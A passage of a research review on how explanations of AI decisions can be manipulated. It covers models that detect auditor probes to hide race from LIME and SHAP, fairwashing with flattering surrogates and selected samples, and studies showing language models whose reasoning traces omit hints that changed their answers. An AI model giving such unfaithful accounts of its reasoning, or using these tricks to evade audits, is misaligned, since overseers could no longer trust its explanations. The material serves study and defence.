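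The biased rules were as extreme as possible, using only race or gender. For two of the datasets, the harmless rule used a random feature that the researchers added as a decoy, and for German Credit it used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack moved the top score away from race or gender. The last column shows how often the models built to fool SHAP still gave the same answer as the biased rule on real records.

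| Dataset | Records | Hidden feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with biased rule (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every real record. On Communities and Crime, the attack on SHAP always succeeded, but the detector misclassified so many real records as probes that a quarter of the real records got a different answer from the one the biased rule would have given. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two decoys. The attack then removed race from first place in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement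 that SHAP scores add up, which tends to spread them over several features.

The model's owner needs a sample of realistic data and some idea of which method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME. The detector must also be fairly accurate. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose above 0.8. SHAP began to be fooled at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. The auditor must also be limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs, since anyone who could read the code would see the two rules. These results show that the deception is possible with ordinary tools, but not that any company has used it.

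#### Probing with realistic data

The obvious remedy is to use probes that the detector cannot distinguish from real records. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) was an early proposal to do this. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested the idea more widely, using software that learns the patterns in a dataset and generates similar records. They gave the attacker the same software, which made the test fairer because a dishonest owner would also adapt.

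Two of the three generators made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many features in that dataset are shares of the same population and have to add up to 100%. The generators probably failed to reproduce such strict relationships, whereas the detector could pick them up. SHAP improved less, perhaps because it still mixes generated values with those of the real record, and the mixture can be unrealistic. An older method called IME, which also estimates Shapley values, resisted the attack fairly well without any changes.

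Better probes have drawbacks even when nobody is cheating. For honest models, the modified LIME gave considerably different explanations from the original, although the modified SHAP hardly differed. The generator also needs data to learn from, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. They add that an inspector doesn't need to defeat the attack every time, since a few explanations that reveal the use of race would be enough to raise the alarm. That helps a regulator who examines hundreds of cases, but not a rejected applicant who sees only her own.

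Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, keep the ordinary probes and check whether the model treats them differently from real records. The auditor collects her own real records and compares the model's answer to each probe with its answers to the most similar records. If the answers to probes are often out of line, the model may be switching its behaviour, and the software can leave the suspicious probes out of the explanation. On real datasets, this method detected the attack by Slack and colleagues and exposed the features it had hidden. They also identify limits in earlier defences. For example, one variant of LIME works only on discrete data and needs an expert to specify by hand which inputs are realistic.

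*SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the attack. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a new explanation method as invulnerable to it, using the same three datasets and biased rules that consist of a single if-statement. Success on this test is encouraging, but the test covers only one published attack on very simple models. The owner of a real model could look for a weakness specific to the new method. Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods treats manipulation as a well-documented problem.

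The evidence so far suggests that defences make cheating harder without ruling it out. To get convincing false maps out of SmoothGrad, Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 percentage points of accuracy on a lenient measure, which counts the model as correct if the right answer is among its top five guesses. A regulator who tested the model could well notice a loss that large. Fooling the unsmoothed methods had lowered accuracy by only about one point, which a developer might accept.

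### Effects on users

Little is known about how people respond to falsified attributions. Ghorbani, Heo, Slack and their colleagues measured success by comparing maps or feature rankings, and did not test whether a doctor, an applicant or a regulator would believe the result. Researchers therefore mostly infer the harm to users from related experiments.

The closest study is by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who showed 41 domain experts different explanations of the same model. The experts' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, even though they were warned that the explanations were not causal. These explanations were selectively built surrogates, not falsified attributions, but a SHAP chart with race removed would give readers the same false reassurance. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tests whether manipulated explanations in words increase trust in wrong answers.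 In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated how much saliency maps made them trust a classification. All the maps were genuine, but the same design would work with falsified ones.

The effect probably depends on what the false attribution looks like. Someone who sees a heat map highlighting a cloud above a truck may well notice that something is wrong, and may then reject a correct classification. But a false chart that lists income and taxes gives a reader no reason for suspicion. When Adebayo and colleagues tested a faulty dog-breed classifier, genuine heat maps made people only slightly warier of it, and a developer who falsified the maps could plausibly remove even that slight wariness.

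## Fairwashing: explanations that make an unfair model look fair

Slack and colleagues had to rebuild a model to hide its use of race from LIME and SHAP. A bank can get a similar effect without changing its model by publishing a readable imitation that looks fairer than the original. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term for creating the false impression that a company's models are fair. They consider a company that expects an audit or a lawsuit.

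To test how well this works, they needed a measure of unfairness. They chose the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a given prediction:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ is the prediction and s marks a person's group. A model that approves 60% of men and 40% of women has a gap of 0.2. A gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt. A model with no gap can also turn down the wrong people in both groups. But anyone who has the decisions and knows each person's group can compute the gap.

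### LaundryML

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that searches for flattering surrogates. Its surrogates are rule lists, which are series of if-then rules that apply in order. The first rule that fits a person settles the prediction, and a default covers everyone whom no rule fits. The program needs only the complex model's answers for a set of people. It then looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

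(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length

Error is one minus the list's fidelity to the model. Unfairness is the list's own demographic parity gap. The user sets β between 0 and 1 to weigh a small gap against a close imitation of the model. λ is the penalty for each rule, so when λ is 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the rest of the sum by more than 0.005.

For example, suppose one list disagrees with the model on 5% of people and has a gap of 0.12, while another of equal length disagrees on 9% and has a gap of 0.06. Without the length penalty, they score 0.064 and 0.084 when β is 0.2, and the first list wins because the lower score is better. When β is 0.7, they score 0.099 and 0.069, so the second list wins, although it imitates the model less closely, because it looks fairer. LaundryML also returns the runners-up, 50 lists per run in the main experiments,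 so a company can pick the one it likes.

The researchers tried this on two datasets. Adult Income comes from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The ProPublica data cover defendants in Florida, and the model predicts who will reoffend within two years. Both models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The researchers imagined a group of people suing the company and demanding one explanation that covers them all. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with no more than half the model's gap.

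| | Adult Income (men and women) | ProPublica (black and white defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap in the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Rank of gender or race among the features, model → list | 2nd → last | 5th → 13th |

The ranks come from FairML, an auditing tool that orders features by their influence on the output. An auditor who ran it on the rule lists would have found little sign of unfairness.

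The census result is more worrying than the ProPublica one, because the ProPublica list gives a different answer from the model for one defendant in four. A competent lawyer would question whether such a list explains the model.

A company can fairwash an explanation for a single complainant more easily than an explanation of its whole model. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income band, from parts of the data where the model treated men and women differently. For each woman, they looked for a rule list that gave her the same answer as the model and had the smallest possible gap in treatment among the people most similar to her. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no gap for each woman. For each of 285 black defendants, they found a list with at most half the model's gap.

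Fidelity is easy to achieve here, because the list has to match the model on only one person. Two women could receive incompatible lists, and neither would know unless they compared letters.

### How much unfairness a high fidelity score can hide

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications from two groups of 500 and approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A surrogate copies every decision except 100 refusals in the second group, which it changes to approvals. It approves 300 people in each group, so it shows no gap, and its fidelity is 90%. If the second group makes up only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, changing 20 decisions is enough to close the gap, and fidelity rises to 98%.

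| | Groups of 500 and 500 | Groups of 900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves | 300 and 200 | 540 and 40 |
| The surrogate approves | 300 and 300 | 540 and 60 |
| Gap in the model | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gap in the surrogate | 0 | 0 |
| Fidelity over everyone | 90% | 98% |
| Fidelity in the second group | 80% | 80% |

To hide a gap of *g* between two groups, a surrogate has to differ from the model on a share *g* × *q* of all decisions, where *q* is the smaller group's share of the applicants. The smaller that group is, the less this lowers the surrogate's fidelity, which is its rate of agreement with the model. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, a surrogate can hide a 20-point gap at 99.8% fidelity.

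A bank that reports 98% fidelity is telling the truth, but its surrogate is wrong about one in five of the people the complaint concerns. A surrogate that was not designed to mislead may have lower fidelity. For example, one that errs at random on 5% of applicants has 95% fidelity and still shows a gap of 18 points. A regulator who simply preferred the higher fidelity would therefore choose the misleading surrogate.

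Applicants for whom the surrogate and the model give different decisions are best placed to notice the mismatch. In the smaller group, the model refuses 60 people, and the surrogate would approve 20 of them. Those 20 people, a third of the refused applicants, could check the published rules against their own records and find that they should have got the loan. The bank could reply that the rules approximate the model well but not perfectly.

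By the same arithmetic, cutting the census gap in the LaundryML results from 0.13 to 0.058 requires changing only 3.6% of decisions, even with groups of equal size, and cutting the ProPublica gap from 0.17 to 0.080 requires changing 4.5%. The rule lists differed from the models on 9.2% and 25.2% of decisions, respectively. Much of the lost fidelity probably comes from reducing a random forest to a few readable rules, and an honest company's rules would lose that fidelity too.

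In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested four datasets, four kinds of complex model, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of unfairness. They found that surrogates built to look fair had only slightly lower fidelity than surrogates built without that aim. A logistic regression surrogate, which adds up weighted features, could have less than half the unfairness of the model it imitated and still reach a fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Taiwanese credit card data.

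The credit card figure means little because the demographic parity gap in those models was only 0.02 or 0.03 to begin with. The COMPAS models had gaps of 0.24 to 0.28, so a surrogate with a gap just under half that size would still look unfair to many readers.

In further experiments for the follow-up, the researchers tested surrogates tailored to one set of plaintiffs on cases not used to build them. The balance of fidelity and unfairness was much the same, although the researchers had suspected that the surrogates would fail on other people. A bank could therefore keep using the false explanation for later applicants.

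A surrogate built to imitate one model could often imitate its replacement too. On the census data, a surrogate for a neural network had a fidelity of 95% to that network and between 93% and 95% to three other kinds of model, although some other combinations failed. Models that learn from the same data tend to make mostly the same decisions, which helps explain this result.

Some models are easier to fairwash than others. Aïvodji and colleagues computed how much the gap can vary among surrogates with a given fidelity, and found a wider range on the census data than on COMPAS. Where the range is narrow, a company can't find a close imitation that looks much fairer than the model. At 100% fidelity, the surrogate makes the same decisions as the model and so has the same gap. It can then hide only which features the model uses, as in the result Lakkaraju and Bastani proved.

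### Choosing which decisions to publish

A fairwashed surrogate misleads people who see its rules but not the bank's decisions. If they ask for the decisions, a dishonest bank can also select which ones to show them.

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider a company that publishes some of its real decisions as evidence of fairness. A bank with two groups of 500 applicants could publish 50 approvals and 50 refusals from each. Every record would be genuine, but the sample would show no gap in approval rates between the groups.

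Someone who knows the city's income distribution may detect this crude version. If approved applicants tend to be richer, changing the proportions of approvals and refusals also changes the incomes in the sample. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore fix how many approvals and refusals to publish from each group, then choose individual records so that the sample resembles the full data as closely as possible. They measure the resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Finding the best selection is a standard optimisation problem, which a computer solves in seconds for a few thousand records.

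They also prove a limit on how well the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common statistical test, can tell such a sample from an honest one. The smaller the Wasserstein distance, the closer the test's performance is to guessing. In experiments on invented loan data, COMPAS and the census data, they produced samples with small gaps that an inspector could not reliably distinguish from honest ones, even with an independent sample from the same population for comparison. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) addresses the same problem with several methods for manipulating the data a company gives an auditor and statistical tests meant to detect the manipulation.

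The trick depends on the company choosing the sample. An auditor can avoid it by drawing records at random from the full list, although she has to trust that the list is complete.

### Choosing the method or the counterfactual

An individual applicant usually gets only a reason for the decision, not rules or data. Goethals and colleagues describe how a company can try several explanations and pick the one it prefers. It can switch explanation methods, change the settings of its current method, or rerun a method that involves chance. Switching methods between customers may attract attention, since one customer might get a bar chart and another a sentence, but customers can't see a changed setting. Rerunning is even simpler. If one run in ten leaves out gender, a bank that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one explanation that omits it.

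Their main examples are counterfactual explanations, which tell people what changes to their data would have reversed the decision. They compared several algorithms on one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the applicant's bank account entry, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. With this much choice, a company can include or leave out almost any feature in its explanation. DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactuals, lets the user list which features it may change, so no counterfactual will mention gender if the user leaves it off the list.

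*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the company's actual criterion for choosing explanations. For example, a bank cherry-picks if it prefers the counterfactual with the fewest changes but reports one with more changes to avoid mentioning gender.

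The weakness of this test is that the company can announce its criterion afterwards. In one of their examples, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan and is unsuccessful. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €3,000 more and be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

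The distance puts all the features on a common scale, where €10,000 of income, five years of age, a change of gender and a change of type of job each count as 1. The first counterfactual, which mentions gender, has a distance of √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044, and the second has a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025. The first is better by number of changes, with two instead of three, but the second is better by distance, by a margin of 0.019. Both criteria are standard, so a bank can look at the candidates, pick the one that doesn't mention gender, and then say that it minimises distance. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with the bank's full code may be unable to detect this.

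### What readers believe

The domain experts in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of trust were law students who reported some knowledge of how judges decide on bail. The researchers first asked 47 of them which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender and to include previous jail time and missed court dates.

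Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite on all four counts. They made it readable so that they could show some participants the model itself. They also built three surrogates, which differed in whether they included the unwanted and the wanted features. All three had a fidelity between 97% and 99%, so differences in fidelity can't account for differences in trust.

Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the surrogates, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The table gives the share who said yes.

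| | Jail and missed court dates absent | Jail and missed court dates included |
|---|---|---|
| **Race and gender included** | 9.1% (the real model) | 10% |
| **Race and gender absent** | 70% | 88% |

The students' written reasons also suggest that race and gender mattered most. Adding the two wanted features did not increase trust while race and gender were still included.

The four groups had only 41 people in total, about ten each, and 9.1% is one person in eleven. A jump from one person to seven or more is still unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% is one or two people. The answers measure trust, not reliance, because nobody had to decide a bail case. Six more students could question the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. That result is encouraging, but six people are far too few to support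 a conclusion.

The students' rule of thumb was to distrust a model if its explanation mentioned race and trust it otherwise. This would work if explanations were accurate and models never used proxies. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the explanation is accurate but the model uses a proxy.

Participants in one study judged whether people on a lending website would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that stated the borrower's gender. Others saw the borrower's university, which revealed gender indirectly because some were women's colleges. Charts showing how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction helped people notice the bias when the chart included gender, but not when it showed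 university instead. A company that drops gender from its model but keeps a proxy can therefore mislead readers with genuine explanations.

Noticing the bias didn't make the decisions fairer, either. With both kinds of model, people who saw explanations agreed more often with the biased advice. In the university version, telling people outright about the bias, which fairwashing hides, helped when they were also told which universities were associated with women or shown the explanations. They then noticed the unfairness and gave more favourable predictions to the disadvantaged group.

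Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, isolated the effect of naming a sensitive feature in an explanation. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, but one relied on gendered words and the other on words about the job. Two groups each saw the words that most influenced one of the models, highlighted using LIME, and a third group saw no highlighting.

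When the highlighted words were gendered, people rated the model as less fair and overrode its advice more often. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, puts the difference from job-related highlighting at 4.5 percentage points. The overrides went against the stereotype, for example by classifying more women as professors, whether or not the advice was wrong. When the highlighted words concerned the job, people followed the stereotype more than those who saw no explanation, for example by classifying male teachers as professors.

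Accuracy was the same in all three groups, and no explanation made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The gendered highlighting reduced the difference in error rates between men and women, but only because it shifted people's errors. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind do not reliably make decisions fairer. Both models gave the same advice, so a fairwasher who swapped the gendered highlights for job-related ones would have got more compliance with the same stereotyped recommendations.

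In Goyal's study, explanations that showed gender made people more likely to accept biased advice, while in Schoeffer's, gendered words made them more likely to reject it. The difference in tasks may explain this. A gendered word is an obviously bad reason for calling someone a teacher, but a borrower's gender appears in a chart alongside more respectable reasons, such as loan size and occupation, and people may find the chart as a whole persuasive.

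A more direct remedy is to show people how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or refuse parole on their own, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers and balanced the advice so that it favoured no group. Average accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the average difference between a participant's accuracy on black and on white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and charts.

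Chance alone would produce a fall of about this size, because the participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce larger differences by luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race would still show an average difference between races of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but these figures suggest that they do. The study doesn't establish whether such charts make people fairer, and a company that wanted to fairwash could falsify the charts too.

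### Known cases

Nobody seems to have caught a real company fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues write about what a company might be tempted to do, Goethals and colleagues describe hypothetical scenarios, and the lender in Hinns's example is fictional. The lack of cases is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because outsiders rarely get the access needed to prove it. On the other hand, a company with something to hide may not bother with a program like LaundryML when a vague letter is cheaper and less risky.

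Intent would also be hard to prove. A bank can justify excluding gender from the features that a counterfactual may change, because applicants want to know what they can do to get the loan and should not be told to change their gender. But this exclusion also prevents the explanations from revealing discrimination against women. Popoola and Sheppard therefore describe fairwashing as a risk inherent in all post hoc explanation, whether or not anyone at the company means to deceive.

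## When language models misstate their own reasons

A language model's self-explanation can leave out gender without anyone planning it, whereas a company has to act to fairwash a model, even if only by picking the more convenient of two counterfactuals. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

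Changing the genders raised the older candidate's share from 26% to 70%, but none of the explanations mentioned gender. They cited age, skills and personality, and the reasons changed depending on which candidate the model chose. One explanation justified choosing the younger candidate by citing her problem-solving skills, while another justified choosing the older one by citing her life experience.

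Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. The omission shows up only when someone changes the input and compares the answers, which is how most tests of self-explanations work.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Researchers don't count cases in which the model keeps its original answer.

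*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked which people were once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answers the Mississippian culture, but switches to the Hohokam when the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks that is the answer. In one response, the reasoning trace leans towards Mississippian but defers to the professor. In another, it states that the Hohokam are associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor. A student who read the second response would learn something false and would not be able to tell from the explanation that the professor's opinion had prompted it.

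Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions where it was wrong. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

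Developers have since trained reasoning models, which generate a long trace before they answer. Chua and Evans found that these did better on the hint test. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. But when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model of either type cited the user's doubt as its reason for changing its answer.

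Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference. Developers trained ordinary models partly on scores from a reward model, which rates whole responses according to human preferences. The reward model can't detect that the answer has switched, and a confident argument for the Hohokam reads better than a hesitant one that ends by deferring to a professor. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct, which put less pressure on the wording of the trace. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a substitute for a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have the developers' reward models.

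Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed its reasons.

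*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Young asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. One hint only changed the order of the options and rarely had any effect. The other five were written statements, and they moved the model to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint in their traces ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often, and the number of parameters a model uses at a time accounted for only 7% of the variation.

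### Mention and dependence

The results depend heavily on how one decides whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Young (2026) graded the same 10,276 cases in several ways in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. One grader looked for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Another used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

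| Hint | Cases | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
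| **All five** | **10,276** | **82.6%** | **69.7%** |

The graders disagreed most on the cases involving the professor. Suppose a trace mentions the professor's view, gives seemingly independent reasons for choosing the Hohokam, and concludes that the professor is right. It passes the phrase search because it mentions the professor. But it presents the agreement as a coincidence, so a grader looking for signs that the answer depended on the professor's view will fail it. In 883 of the professor cases, only the phrase-and-panel method counted the trace as faithful, while the reverse happened in two.

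The choice of grader also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models under one grader and seventh under the other. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% or 74.8% on these data, depending on the grader. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported 39% for the same model, using subtler hints and a different grading prompt. Young concludes that rates from studies with different graders can't be compared. He doesn't call either grader correct, but dependence is the better standard for someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did, though a bare mention still gives a careful reader something to follow up.

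Under the Sonnet grader, traces acknowledged rule-breaking hints more often than social ones. The figure for the earlier-conversation hint is low, perhaps partly because some answers would have changed without the hint, leaving no influence to acknowledge. Only about 11% of answers changed with that hint, and Chua and Evans found that models switch 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason.

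In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. Their responses mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it. When a follow-up message asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta infers that the models notice hints and choose not to report them.

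That inference is too strong, because the original question was still in the conversation, so the model could find the hint by rereading it, and the follow-up practically invited a yes. Prompting models to report hints can also produce false reports. Models told to look for hints and report them did so in every trial of Mehta's main experiment, but in the control experiment they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

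### Ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning by asking plain yes-or-no questions in both directions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one trace it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answer is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those traces, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

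Each trace makes sense by itself, but no single rule about geography produces both. In other pairs, the model kept the same argument but changed the facts, giving different release dates for the same film depending on which film the question named first.

The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across the group of similar questions, and the errors went in the direction of that lean. By this standard, the rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning trace. Allowing Claude a much longer trace raised its rate slightly. With the longer trace, Claude made up reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously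 declined to answer for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards an answer first and then justifies it in the trace. They acknowledge that changing the wording may instead change which facts the model retrieves, in which case the trace could accurately describe a mistaken line of reasoning. One reason they favour rationalisation is that they could partially detect the lean in the model's internal activity before the trace began, but they do not regard the cause as settled.

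### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests work only on models that follow hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests will lose their value because better models are harder to mislead. Some models are still misled, since hints moved the models Young tested to the wrong answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average. But a test that also works on models that ignore hints would be useful.

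Mayne and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the patient's profile, the model's answer and the profile of a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If the model based its first answer on age and the explanation gives age as the reason, the prediction made with the explanation should be better.

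The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The divisor is 0.20 because an observer who is already right 80% of the time can improve by at most 20 percentage points. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they misled the observer overall.

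The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped overall, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain averaged 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and subject the explanations didn't help at all.

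Some of the remaining errors occur because models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which makes them hard to predict even from a perfect explanation. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with its explanations.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models and around 7% for leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The men died both times, which suggests that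 gender mattered more than the stated principle. A single pair of answers could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same dilemma, and its explanation failed in the same way.

When the models predicted people's incomes, a change in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while a change in a protected characteristic (sex, race or age) made little difference. Mayne and colleagues therefore think that most of these failures come from the difficulty of putting complicated criteria into words.

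An explanation might help an observer just by being sensible. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced larger gains in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They are probably right, because the difference is consistent, but it is small. Depending on the model family, an outsider with no access to the model's internal workings could supply 88% to 95% of the benefit. The observers apparently learned mostly the kind of reason that any competent model would give for that answer. Such reasons are often correct, because models tend to weigh the same facts in similar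 ways. They are least useful when a model has an unusual bias, which is when an auditor would most want an explanation.

### Do reasoning traces explain anything?

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace should not count as an explanation until someone has verified that it meets four conditions. Each step must make a difference, the answer must depend on the steps, the trace must disclose every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A trace can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a trace might give the long side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value of 13 without noting the change. The final answer may be right, but it did not come from the written steps.

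They also doubt that text can describe what happens inside a language model, which carries out many computations in parallel, while the trace lists steps one at a time. In work they cite, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying.

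Researchers still often rely on traces. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces are faithful. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out, and a trace that omits the hint may still correctly describe the rest of the reasoning. They support this with three kinds of experiment, mostly on small models.

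In the simplest experiment, the researchers replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, although in most settings the majority of traces made no difference by this measure.

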